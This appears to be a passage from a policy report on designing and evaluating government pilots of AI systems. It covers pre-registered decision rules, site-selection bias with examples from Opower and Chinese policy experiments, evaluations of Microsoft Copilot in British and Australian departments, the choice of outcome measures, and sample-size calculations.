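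4. Write a detailed plan for analysing the data, including who will do it.
5. Communicate with the people affected, in both directions, at every stage.

The auditors used the practices to judge a pilot that Congress had ordered and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) led, on cutting paperwork for organisations that receive federal grants and contracts. Five of the pilot's six grant tests had clear objectives, but only one gave specific details on how its findings could apply more widely.

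The contracts half of the pilot was much worse. Officials meant to test a central website where construction contractors would file payroll reports, but they did not explain in their plan how anyone would analyse the data. The law also required twelve months of data before the pilot ended in May 2017, but testing would not begin until late summer 2016. Officials replied that data collection had begun in May 2015, when they opened a website for public comments. They said the commenters were participants in the pilot, though none of the comments had mentioned the payroll reports.

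In June 2016, OMB added an analysis plan to the design and more detail on how the pilot could be scaled up, and GAO accepted that the design now at least partly reflected all five practices. These changes were apparently not enough to fix the contracts half of the pilot. In 2019, GAO found that the contracts and grants halves had differed considerably in design and results, and that the guidance OMB issued afterwards covered only grants.

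A more recent audit, GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024), was much more favorable. It found that two pilots for Login.gov fully met four of the five practices. Login.gov lets people use one account for many federal websites and verifies their identity. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs it, used the pilots to bring its identity checks into line with 2017 federal guidelines. One pilot tested in-person checks with the Postal Service, and the other tested remote checks. But GSA had set no completion date for the remote pilot, so Login.gov still did not meet the guidelines. The auditors asked for a date and a plan for recording lessons. By March 2025 GSA had finished the pilot, and an outside reviewer had helped confirm that the checks worked as intended. Login.gov then offered them to all users.

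The audit helped get a drifting pilot finished, but its standard was weaker than the one in this section. In 2016 the third practice called for observable and measurable criteria, while the version applied to Login.gov called for agencies to "identify and document lessons learned". Neither version would have required GSA to name a rate of wrongly rejected users at which it would withhold the service. An agency could follow all five practices after signing a contract for full adoption, when its pilot could no longer inform that decision.

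Recording lessons is still useful, especially for the next purchase. Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, and GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) urges them to learn from how they bought it. But agencies write lessons after the results are in, when everyone knows which conclusion would be convenient.

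### Registering the rule and changing it

Jacobzone and colleagues recommend that evaluators write a pre-analysis plan and set out how the results are likely to be used. The plan limits p-hacking, which means rerunning an analysis with different settings until it gives a striking result. It fixes how the benefits agency will calculate the error rate, but it does not commit the agency to do anything about a high one. The agency should therefore register a decision rule along with it, for example:

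> On 1 October the director of operations will decide whether to equip all 200 offices, run a second trial or end the contract. She will equip all the offices if the average wait falls by at least three days and the trial rules out an error rate more than one percentage point above that of the comparison offices. She will end the contract if the error rate is clearly more than one point higher. She will order a second trial after any other result.

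Anyone can then compare the decision with the rule. The director can still legally depart from the rule, but if she does, she has to explain why in public.

A serious objection is that such rules are too rigid for AI. If the supplier replaces the underlying model in the third month of a trial, a threshold chosen for the old model may be too lenient or too strict for the new one. Prices may also fall, or a rival product may appear. An agency that still followed its rule could reject a system that had since become good, or buy one that was already out of date. AI companies face a similar difficulty with the thresholds in their safety frameworks.

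Institutions can partly address software upgrades by setting thresholds for outcomes rather than for how the software behaves. A limit on wrongful refusals should still apply after an upgrade, because a wrongful refusal does a claimant the same harm whichever model drafted it. An upgrade would probably invalidate a limit on how often caseworkers edit the drafts, because a new model may produce a different kind of draft.

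The agency can also revise its criteria openly, as long as it does so before anyone involved has seen the results. Drug trials have long worked this way. Under ICH E9, the international guideline on statistics for clinical trials, researchers can update their analysis plan until they learn which patients had which treatment, and they should record when they finalised the plan and when they learned the treatments. Under the CONSORT extension, researchers should report any changes made to a pilot's methods or measurements after it began, with the reasons. The benefits agency should date any change to its rule, give the reason, name the person who approved it, and keep the original on the public record.

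Results are harder to hide in an office than in a drug trial, because caseworkers know whether they have the system and talk to their managers. Officials who ran Individual Budgets had formed a favourable view from the sites well before the trial results came out. The agency can have the evaluators withhold the comparison of error rates from anyone who can change the rule. It cannot stop staff from talking, so each amendment to the rule should also state what its author already knew about the pilot.

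If the model changes during the trial, results from the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one, and revising the threshold does not solve that problem. The simplest policy is to freeze the software during the trial and make changes in the exploratory phase before it, as the Treasury's *Test and Learn* guidance suggests. If a freeze is impractical, the agency can agree with the supplier beforehand which changes are minor and which restart the count of claims. The US Food and Drug Administration uses a related approach for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a list of planned changes and the tests each must pass. Once the regulator authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

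Sometimes a good reason to change the rule appears only after the results are in. The pilot might reveal a type of error that nobody had thought to measure. The agency should act on that finding, and if the error is dangerous, it should stop using the system at once. But if the new criterion makes the system look better than the old one did, the agency should test the system against it on fresh claims before relying on it, because the data that suggested the criterion will almost always satisfy it.

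## Choosing the sites and the participants

The benefits agency's decision rule applies results from some of its offices to all 200. If the offices in the trial respond to the AI system differently from the rest, the results have site-selection bias and the rule will mislead the director. Assigning the system to caseworkers by lot makes the comparison fair within each office, but it does not remove bias from how the offices came to take part.

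### The size of the bias

Let τ be the system's effect in an office, in minutes saved per claim, and let p be the probability that the office joins the pilot. E stands for an average over all 200 offices. Offices enter the pilot in proportion to p, so a pilot of reasonable size will find an average effect of about E[pτ] ÷ E[p]. The bias follows in two lines:

Cov(p, τ) = E[pτ] − E[p] × E[τ]

E[pτ] ÷ E[p] − E[τ] = Cov(p, τ) ÷ E[p]

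The average effect in the chosen offices exceeds the average in all offices by the covariance of effect and selection probability, divided by the mean selection probability. The covariance is positive if offices with larger effects are more likely to join.

Suppose the agency asks for volunteers, and the offices are of two kinds (the numbers are invented):

| | Offices | Minutes saved per claim | Share that volunteers | Volunteers |
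|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 40 | 10 | 50% | 20 |
| Ordinary | 160 | 2 | 5% | 8 |

The 28 volunteers save an average of (20 × 10 + 8 × 2) ÷ 28 ≈ 7.7 minutes a claim. The average across all 200 offices is (40 × 10 + 160 × 2) ÷ 200 = 3.6 minutes, which is about 4.1 minutes lower. The formula gives the same gap. The mean selection probability is 28 ÷ 200 = 0.14 and the covariance is 1.08 − 0.14 × 3.6 = 0.576, so the gap is 0.576 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 4.1 minutes.

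The agency would expect to save nearly 129,000 hours a year on a million claims but would actually save 60,000. If the licence and the extra checking cost as much as five minutes of a caseworker's time per claim, the agency would buy the system and lose money on it. The 172 offices that did not volunteer would save even less, an average of 2.9 minutes a claim.

A different number of volunteers would not change the bias. If a weaker appeal halved every office's chance of joining, the covariance and the mean probability would both halve, and the bias would still be 4.1 minutes. Bouyamourn (2025) points out in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* that a randomised trial correctly estimates the effect in its own sites, so its results alone cannot show how far those sites differ from the others.

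The bias can also run the other way. An office that likes new technology may already have good templates and a fast filing system, which would leave less for the AI drafts to improve.

### Opower's 111 trials

Measuring site-selection bias takes many sound trials of the same programme, and few programmes have had more than a handful. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) studied an exception, a programme run by the American company Opower. Opower works with electricity utilities to send households a two-page letter that compares their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to save. By February 2013, it had run 111 randomised trials of the programme at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households.

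Allcott used the first ten trials, with 508,000 households, to predict the average effect in the next 101. This should have been easy, because the ten sites were spread across the country, the letters were much the same everywhere, and only about 0.6 per cent of households opted out in the first year. Allcott also had detailed household records, including income, education, house size, electric heating and whether the house had a pool.

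In the first ten sites, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7 per cent in the first year. Allcott used these results to predict the effect in the later sites, adjusting for differences between households in two ways. One method estimated how the effect varied with each household characteristic, then applied the average characteristics of the later sites. The other gave more weight to households that resembled those in the later sites. The predictions were 0.66 and 0.41 percentage points too high, compared with a true average of 1.26 per cent. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

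Adjusting with half a million household records did not remove the bias, and one of the adjustments made it worse. Homes with electric heating saved more electricity and were more common in the later sites (36 per cent against 12 per cent in the earlier ones). The first method therefore raised its prediction to about 1.9 per cent, when the prediction should have fallen.

Reweighting by household characteristics could not correct for differences between the utilities. It assumes that two households with the same recorded characteristics would respond alike whichever utility sent the letter. Some relevant characteristics, such as who owned the utility, were the same for every household in a site, and ten sites were too few to estimate their effects. On these characteristics, 61 of the 101 later sites fell outside the range of the first ten.

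Allcott found several reasons for the decline. Utilities often began with their heaviest users, who had more to cut, and later sent the letters to other customers. Largely for this reason, each further site at the same utility did about 0.09 points worse than the one before. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until early results were in and conservation rules had tightened. The letters had less effect on their customers, perhaps because those customers gave them less attention.

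Apart from the focus on heavy users, little of this was deliberate. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 utilities to get their first ten, and neither they nor the utilities knew much about where the letters would work best. A benefits agency that invites volunteers in good faith should expect a similar result.

Utility-level data explained more of the decline from earlier to later sites than household data did, but that was still just under a third. Allcott concluded that even 111 trials might not give an unbiased prediction for the whole country.

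Opower is only one programme, and its letters reduced electricity use at every site. An overstatement of a third to a half changes a decision only if the programme's cost falls between the predicted and actual benefits. But a letter is about as uniform as a treatment can be. The effect of an AI system that drafts benefit decisions depends on how carefully caseworkers check the drafts, so it could easily vary more from office to office.

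In a more worrying example from surgery, two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck, and admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The results were good, and use of the operation nearly doubled. Allcott describes a later study that found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been the better choice for some patients. The entry rules were sensible, but they made the results a poor guide for other hospitals.

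### China's policy experiments

Since the 1980s, China's central government has regularly tried out policies in selected places before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, found that most of these experiments took place in better-off localities, that local politicians made unusual efforts during them, and that the central government did not fully account for either. Their earlier working paper (Wang and Yang, 2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 experiments between 1980 and 2020.

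For each experiment, they compared income per head in participating and non-participating places, using figures from the year before it began. If a province had chosen certain counties, they compared those counties only with others in the same province. The participating places were richer in 80.7 per cent of the experiments, and in about half the difference was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level.

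This was not official policy, since the commission that oversees many of the experiments states that sites "should be fairly representative". The choice of richer places also did not seem to reflect a need for skilled administrators, because experiments run by a single ministry were at least as skewed as more complex ones.

Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the skew to conflicting incentives within the government. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment had a 22 per cent higher chance of promotion, and prefectures joined more experiments when their leader had better promotion prospects. Ministers also favoured places they knew. When a ministry's new minister had once worked in a province, that province received about 29 per cent more of the ministry's experiments. The comparison follows the same province and ministry before and after the change, so the increase cannot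 be explained by ministers coming from provinces that always hosted many experiments.

Measuring extra effort was harder. A county that joins a farming experiment may spend more on farming because it has had a good year, or because every county is doing so. Wang and Yang accounted for both possibilities by comparing the county's farm spending with its spending in other categories that year and with farm spending in other counties, allowing for how much the county usually spent on farming. An experiment raised spending in the relevant category by about 5 per cent, and by more where leaders had stronger career incentives. Counties that had not taken part made no such increase when a policy went national.

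To find out whether the central government allowed for these advantages, the researchers looked for windfalls that the policy had not caused. They could identify these because Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for building, and how much they earn depends partly on the local terrain and on national interest rates. A doubling of a trial county's land revenue in a given year raised the chance of national adoption by 2.9 percentage points. If the government had fully discounted local luck, these windfalls would not have made adoption more likely.

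A change of local leader during an experiment provided a similar test. If the new leader's career incentives were one standard deviation stronger than the old leader's, the policy was 7.1 percentage points more likely to go national.

These shifts are modest, given that about 54 per cent of the experiments became national policy anyway. They show that the government did not fully correct for local advantages, but not how much it did correct for them. The land test is also reliable only if a windfall influenced the national decision solely through the experiment's apparent results, and a newly rich county might also have lobbied more effectively. Still, failing to correct for local advantages could have large consequences. Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local growth was 74 per cent smaller in the rest of the country than in the places that had tried it, though this figure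 combines differences in sites, effort and delivery.

One experiment in China gave counties more control over their finances. It began mainly in richer counties, which benefited, and later moved to poorer ones, whose economies did worse. If the experiment had stopped after its first two years, the results would have looked much better. Wang and Yang estimate that a national version would have had no net effect, with gains in some counties and losses in others. China never extended the experiment nationwide.

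Site-selection bias is not universal. Wang and Yang cite research that found little of it in cash-transfer and microcredit trials run by two academic networks. Vaganay found no sign that committed British governments favoured better-performing Jobcentre districts. The bias is probably worst where the people who choose or offer the sites gain from a good result.

### Random and stratified draws

The simplest remedy is to list every office that might adopt the system and choose the trial offices at random. Every office then has the same probability of selection, so the covariance is zero. If the agency drew 28 of its 200 offices this way, their average effect would typically differ from the true average of 3.6 minutes by about 0.6 minutes, compared with 4.1 minutes for the volunteers.

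Drawing offices by lot works only if they cannot refuse. If they can, and keen offices accept half the time while ordinary ones accept 5 per cent of the time, the bias is again 4.1 minutes, the same as if the agency had asked for volunteers. Something like this happened to a large American evaluation of job training in the 1980s. According to Allcott, its designers had hoped to draw sites at random within 20 groups, but only 16 of the 200 sites they approached eventually agreed.

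An agency has more power to make its own offices join a pilot than a researcher has over independent training centres. A manager who is made to take part may use the system half-heartedly, but that is no reason to leave the office out. The same manager would have to use it in a full roll-out, so the reluctance is part of the effect the agency needs to measure.

The agency can choose the offices itself, but it should not control everything else centrally. It can still let the offices organise their own work around the software. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) found in *Laboratories of Autocracy* that China's move towards central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation of policies, often at an economic cost.

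A random draw is less reliable when the agency can afford only a few sites. If it drew four offices, there would be a 41 per cent chance that none of them was keen. In a stratified draw, the agency sorts offices into groups that are likely to respond differently, then draws some from each. The gain depends on how well the groups predict the effect. When Allcott split the Opower sites into two groups by income and environmentalism, the typical error fell by only about 6.5 per cent, and only with fewer than 14 sites. Simple random draws did much better than using the sites in the order they had joined.

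The agency cannot look up which offices are keen, but it can ask for volunteers and group the offices by their answers. It could then draw 14 offices from the 28 volunteers and 14 from the 172 others, and require all of them to take part. Volunteers would make up half of the trial but only 14 per cent of the agency's offices, so the evaluators would weight each group's result by its share of the agency: 0.14 × 7.7 + 0.86 × 2.9 ≈ 3.6 minutes. The agency would also learn how much worse the system does in offices that did not volunteer.

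### Algorithms that choose representative sites

If a trial can include only a handful of sites, it may be better to choose them by calculation. Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem*, treat the choice like that of a company deciding where to build a few warehouses so that every customer is close to one. For every pair of sites i and j, the researcher sets a bound C(i, j) on how much their effects could differ, usually based on how different the sites look on paper. The algorithm then finds the set S of at most k trial sites that minimises

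Σⱼ min C(i, j), taking the smallest value over the trial sites i in S

Each place that might adopt the policy is matched with its most similar trial site, and the total mismatch is as small as possible.

Suppose five offices differ only in their share of complex claims, which is 10, 12, 14, 30 and 32 per cent, and the agency can afford two trial sites. It can measure the total mismatch by adding up the gaps, in percentage points, between each office and the trial site closest to it in that share. Choosing the offices with 12 and 30 per cent gives 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 6, and no other pair gives a lower total. Choosing the two offices with the simplest caseloads gives 0 + 0 + 2 + 18 + 20 = 40. A random draw of two would miss either the low group or the high group four times in ten.

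Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, among non-random choices, this method minimises the worst-case loss from wrong decisions to adopt or refuse, provided effects may differ enough between sites. In a deliberately unfavourable example with two sites, the worst-case loss from any non-random choice was 60 per cent higher than the lowest that randomisation could achieve.

Someone also has to decide which characteristics the method considers and how much weight each gets. The researchers acknowledge that there is no obvious best way to do this and that the choice will affect which sites the algorithm picks. They tried the method on 41 migration routes in Bangladesh, where an earlier trial had taught families to receive money by mobile phone from relatives working in the city. The researchers who ran that trial had picked a route where the training seemed likely to work, but the algorithm picked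 a more typical one.

Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, look for the sites whose results would most improve decisions about all the others, using earlier trial data and a model of how families send money. They calculate that a trial in one randomly chosen site could be almost worthless. Running trials where the expected effect was largest, and assuming the same effect elsewhere, could be worse than running no trial at all.

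That second result is a strong argument against showcase sites. The comparison with random selection is less fair, because the random trials could support only one yes-or-no recommendation covering all sites, while the optimal method could recommend the programme in some places and not others. The calculations also assume that the researchers' own model is correct. In Bangladesh, Montiel Olea and colleagues found that the two methods chose different routes when only one site was allowed.

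Both methods assume that the researcher knows which sites the policy will eventually reach. Bouyamourn considers what happens if later sites are weaker than any on the list, and proposes an algorithm that guards against a shift in a direction the researcher names in advance. Bouyamourn tested it on data from a Tennessee experiment on class sizes in 75 schools, using each of six methods to choose trial schools from a random 40. The other 35 stood in for later adopters, with their characteristics altered to make them more disadvantaged. The table gives the average error in the predicted effect, in test-score points, for four of the methods.

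| Way of choosing schools | No shift | Shift of 1 standard deviation | Shift of 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 1.63 | 4.18 | 7.30 |
| Stratified draw | 2.58 | 1.75 | 4.15 |
| Nearest-site method of Montiel Olea and colleagues | 0.37 | 3.83 | 6.95 |
| Bouyamourn's method | 0.40 | 1.22 | 2.21 |

Bouyamourn's method had an advantage because it was given the direction of the shift, which a real agency would have to guess. The ranking of the other methods also varies between tests. In a second test, on microcredit in Morocco, stratified draws did worse than random ones when the later villages had fewer business opportunities. *AExGym* (2024), a set of test problems for experimental design, includes the task of predicting whether a programme would help or harm in places that had not tried it. On that task, a standard optimal-design method also did worse than picking sites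 at random.

For an agency with 200 offices and room for a few dozen in the trial, a stratified random draw is the safer choice. It gives some protection against differences that nobody thought to record, which were the main problem at Opower. An algorithm makes more sense when the trial can include only three or four sites, because a random draw could then easily miss a whole type of office.

### Weak sites and reweighting

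An average can hide serious harm in a few places. Suppose the AI system leaves the error rate unchanged in 180 offices but raises it by eight percentage points in 20 offices with high staff turnover, where new caseworkers sign whatever the software drafts. The average rise across all 200 offices is 0.8 points, within the agency's limit of one point. A random draw of 28 offices would include only about three of the high-turnover offices, too few to reveal much about them.

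The agency should therefore choose a higher proportion of the weak offices than of the others. It could take ten of the 20 weak offices and 18 of the other 180, report the two groups separately, and give the weak group a weight of 10 per cent in the overall average. This makes the average somewhat less precise, but it lets the agency approve the system for most offices and withhold it from those where it does harm.

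There is even more reason to choose weak offices if earlier trials have already covered the strong ones. *From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2019) recommends that researchers who want to learn how effects vary add the sites that differ most from those already studied, because existing evidence predicts the effects at those sites least reliably.

Reweighting can also correct a trial that has already used volunteers, but only under strict conditions. If the agency could tell that 20 of its 28 volunteers were keen and eight were ordinary, it could give the keen group a weight of 20 per cent and the ordinary group 80 per cent, and recover the true 3.6 minutes. But personnel records don't include keenness, and reweighting by caseload or office size would leave most of the bias in place if those have little to do with it. If no ordinary office had volunteered, there would be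 no results to give the extra weight to. Even in the favourable case, four fifths of the answer would rest on eight offices, so reweighting is better used to supplement a good draw than to replace one.

### Caseworkers and claims

The same formula applies within an office, with caseworkers or claims replacing offices. Caseworkers who like new software are more likely to volunteer and probably benefit more from it. Government trials of Microsoft's Copilot assistant that use volunteers also face this problem. If managers send only simple claims to the AI system, the trial will provide little evidence about complicated ones, where a wrongful refusal may be more likely.

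Medical researchers have long made such exclusions. Bouyamourn notes that drug trials often leave out elderly patients and people with common medical conditions, which can make a drug look more effective than it is in ordinary use.

Opower avoided most of this problem by sending letters to everyone selected unless they asked to stop. The agency could likewise include by default all caseworkers in a trial office and all claims of the types it intends to automate. If it has to exclude some claims for safety, such as disability claims, it should count them and leave them out of any later approval, because the trial won't have tested the system on them.

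### When capable sites should go first

None of this matters much if the agency only wants to know whether the system can be made to run. A well-run office with good technical staff can show quickly, at low cost and with little risk to claimants, whether the software can read the agency's scanned forms and keep running on a busy Monday, and whether the evaluators can link each draft to a later appeal. If the software cannot read the forms there, it will not read them at other offices.

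Allcott does not criticise utilities for starting with their most responsive customers, which is cost-effective when capacity is limited or nobody knows how well a programme works. The problem arises when people use the first results to predict how everyone else will respond.

Success in a capable office is weak evidence. Experienced caseworkers may catch bad drafts that new staff would sign, so a low error rate may reflect their skill more than the software's quality. Its managers will also probably work hard to make the trial succeed. A failure to save time is also inconclusive, because an efficient office may have had little time to save.

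The agency could therefore begin in three or four strong offices and test only whether the system works technically and whether staff can use it. It should not use those offices' time savings and error rates as evidence for adoption, and it should draw the sites for the main trial from the full list of offices.

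## Choosing the comparison and the outcome measures

Once the benefits agency has selected its trial offices fairly, it must still decide what to compare them with and what to measure. Two British evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software, show how much both choices matter.

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies between October and December 2024, and users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, also studied its own 1,000 licences. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), found no evidence that time savings had led to higher productivity. The two findings are compatible because the evaluators measured different things and neither team had a counterfactual.

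### Two evaluations of Copilot

The 26 minutes come from a single survey question. Towards the end of the trial, users estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day by choosing a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the midpoint of each band, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and averaged the answers.

Every respondent had to guess how long the work would have taken without Copilot. Respondents were also more likely to use Copilot than licence holders in general. Only 2 per cent of them had never used it, whereas about 20 per cent of all licence holders did not use it in a typical month. The 7,115 respondents reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. If everyone else had saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 licences would have been about nine minutes a day (26 × 7,115 ÷ 20,000).

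Usage records are another reason for caution about the daily saving of 26 minutes. Licence holders at the Department for Business and Trade averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. If they were typical of the wider trial, each action would have had to save about 23 minutes to produce that saving.

The department's own evaluators collected more detail by having licence holders keep a diary for one week in November, recording how long each task took with Copilot and estimating how long it would have taken without it. Users also noted whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task anyway. If the answer to either question was no, the evaluators counted the time as a loss. This adjustment reduced the apparent saving for data analysis from two hours per task to 0.6 hours, and changed the result for generating images from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half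 an hour. Drafting documents held up best, with a saving of 1.3 hours.

The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and a second analyst marked the work without knowing who had used it. Copilot users summarised two reports better and faster, in about 13 minutes instead of 42. They also made slides faster, in 11 minutes instead of 18, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. In Excel they were slower and less accurate. Each comparison involved only five or six people, so the results prove very little about Copilot. But an evaluator who recorded only the time would have counted the slides as a success.

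The finding on productivity is weak, and the evaluation left open whether Copilot makes a department more productive. The evaluators explained that productivity gains were "not a key aim" and that they had collected limited data on them. Six colleagues without Copilot told them they had noticed no improvement in the people who had it. Some users said they spent the time they saved on strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

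The department came close to running a randomised controlled trial. It gave about 70 per cent of the licences to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of other staff. It could have made a fair comparison by drawing another 300 people from the same list, leaving them without Copilot and asking both groups the same questions. Instead, it pooled the random sample with the volunteers. Only about 18 per cent of the random sample returned a usable diary, compared with roughly 35 per cent of the volunteers, so the diaries mostly described the experience of people who had asked for the software.

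### The decisions that followed

Neither evaluation specified a result that would have ruled out adopting Copilot. The Department for Business and Trade withdrew the licences when its pilot ended and said the findings would inform internal recommendations. It was still assessing value for money when it published the evaluation in August 2025.

The pilot could have informed the decision about who should have a licence. Thomas and Woolgar (2025), in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, say that part of the work was to identify the groups that might benefit most. Neurodiverse staff were more satisfied than others, and several people with disabilities told interviewers that Copilot had helped them considerably. The statistical evidence is weak, because the evaluators ran 14 tests on health conditions and one or two would be expected to pass their loosest threshold by chance. Even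 so, offering licences to these staff first would have been a sensible use of the results.

Other public bodies bought Copilot on a large scale. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, started with 32,000 licences in October 2025 and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that this followed a pilot that projected savings of two million hours a year. NHS England's rollout in June 2026 was larger. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the decision followed a trial with 30,000 people and a reported saving of 43 minutes a day.

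It is hard to know how much these figures influenced the decisions, but more accurate ones might not have changed them. iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain* reports an estimate by Australia's Treasury that a licence for a mid-level official would pay for itself if it freed 13 minutes a week for more valuable work. A saving of 26 minutes a day is ten times that, and even the pessimistic nine minutes a day comes to about 46 minutes a week. Salaries and prices differ in Britain, and the Australian figure covers only the licence, but few plausible estimates of the time saved would have been a reason not to buy.

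Whether the licence is worth buying depends much more on what staff do with the saved time, and whether their work gets worse, than on exactly how many minutes they save. For the licence to break even, staff would have to spend a tenth of the saved time on valuable work if they save 26 minutes a day, and more than a quarter if they save nine. An evaluator who measures the minutes precisely but never asks how staff use them has probably focused on the wrong question.

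### Evaluations with a comparison group

HMRC avoided relying on volunteers by allocating 3,000 licences at random across its job roles. According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, the time participants reported saving came to about 60 minutes in a full-time week after HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey. That is 12 minutes a day, less than half the cross-government figure, and it still relies on users' own estimates.

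The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) included a large comparison group. The trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025 and involved 3,549 staff. The evaluators surveyed 1,716 people with Copilot and 2,535 without it, and compared how long the two groups spent on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information.

The raw difference was 10 minutes a day in Copilot's favour. Adjusting for grade, age, job and health barely changed it. But when the evaluators also adjusted for interest in AI, the estimate rose to 19 minutes, which became the headline result. They had at least chosen this model before collecting the data. They attributed the increase to AI enthusiasts spending longer on such tasks anyway, which hides part of the saving in a simple comparison.

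That may be true, but they measured people's initial interest months after Copilot users got the software. Someone who found it useful may have remembered being keener than they were. Adjusting for an answer that Copilot influenced can introduce bias instead of removing it. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were 7 to 12 minutes for the simple comparison and 17 to 22 for the full model. These do not overlap, so the choice of adjustments mattered more than chance did.

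The 19-minute figure is also hard to interpret because it averages the estimates for the eight tasks, which range from 9 to 26 minutes and add up to 155 minutes a day. Few people do all eight tasks every day, but only 30 per cent of users reported saving more than an hour in total. Copilot probably saved these staff some time, but the survey is a poor measure of how much.

The Department for Work and Pensions acknowledged most of these weaknesses. It gave out licences first come, first served, often with a manager's help, and collected no data before the trial. It also left out frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, so the benefits agency could not use the results to predict how AI drafts would affect its caseworkers, even if every estimate were correct.

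The Australian Treasury (2025) tried another check on self-reports by surveying managers as well as participants in a 14-week Copilot trial with 218 staff. A manager may notice that a report is late or badly written when its author does not. But managers usually know who has the software, and they too have to guess how the work would have gone without it. The Digital Transformation Agency (2024), which coordinated the wider Australian trial, asked how far the promise of generative AI would turn into real use by public servants. That is a reasonable first question, but public servants could use the tools heavily without any benefit to the public.

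### From satisfaction to outcomes for the public

The possible measures form a ladder, from what staff think of a technology up to what it does for the people they serve. For the benefits agency, the rungs might look like this:

| Rung | Measure | Source | Earliest useful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether caseworkers like the drafts | Survey | Weeks |
| Time saved | Minutes spent on each claim | Computer logs | Weeks |
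| Output | Claims decided per week and the average wait | Agency records | About three months |
| Quality | Share of decisions that are wrong | Independent check of a random sample | Three to six months |
| Outcomes and harms | Wrongful refusals, debt and missed rent | Appeals and interviews with claimants | Nine months or more |

Good results on one measure do not guarantee good results on the next. Caseworkers may enjoy using software that saves them no time. They may save ten minutes a claim but spend the time on other duties, so that claimants wait just as long. They may decide more claims but get more of them wrong. Even if the overall error rate stays the same, claimants may be harmed because wrongful refusals have risen while wrongful awards have fallen.

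Measures on the lower rungs, such as usage and satisfaction, are attractive because they are cheap and quick to collect. Microsoft supplies a dashboard that counts active users, and a survey takes a few days to write. A three-month pilot is long enough to find out whether people like a product, but too short to follow an appeal. Office software is particularly hard to judge on the higher rungs because nobody has a good unit of output for a policy official, whereas benefit claims are much easier to count. The Government Digital Service could not establish how its participants had spent the time they saved.

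Sponsors also have an incentive to measure time saved, because minutes convert easily into money and make a good headline. One example is Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, which reports on AI assistants for government programmers. A sponsor who already has a number like that gains little by checking whether the programs got better. Measuring outcomes such as serious harms can also require many more cases, because those harms are rare.

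The agency should therefore choose its main measure by asking which result would change its decision. If it wants the system to cut waits, it should measure waits and set a limit on the errors it will accept. Satisfaction is still worth recording because it can help explain a failure. If waits do not fall, the agency needs to know whether caseworkers disliked the drafts or used them and found they made no difference.

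### How many offices a trial needs

A trial also has to be large enough to detect an effect that matters. For an average, such as the minutes spent on a claim, the standard formula for the number of people in each of two equal groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest effect worth detecting, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much caseworkers differ. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size δ. By a common convention, 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect. To detect one, the agency needs 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392 caseworkers in each group.

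The formula assumes that every caseworker provides independent information. Caseworkers in the same office share a manager, a local population and a set of habits, so their results tend to resemble each other. The intra-office correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between offices. If the agency gives the system to whole offices with m caseworkers each, it has to multiply the sample by the design effect:

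1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45

The requirement rises to 392 × 3.45 ≈ 1,350 caseworkers in each group. With 50 caseworkers per office, the pilot needs 28 offices with the system and 28 without it. Even a correlation as small as 0.05 means that the 50 caseworkers in an office provide only as much information as about 14 independent ones.

Suppose caseworkers' average times per claim have a standard deviation of 25 minutes (another invented figure). Then 0.2 standard deviations is five minutes, the saving at which the system paid for itself in the earlier example. The table shows what trials of different sizes could detect with 80 per cent probability.

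| Offices in each group | Caseworkers in each group | Smallest detectable effect, in standard deviations | In minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.74 | 18 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.47 | 12 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.33 | 8 |
| 28 | 1,400 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.10 | 3 |

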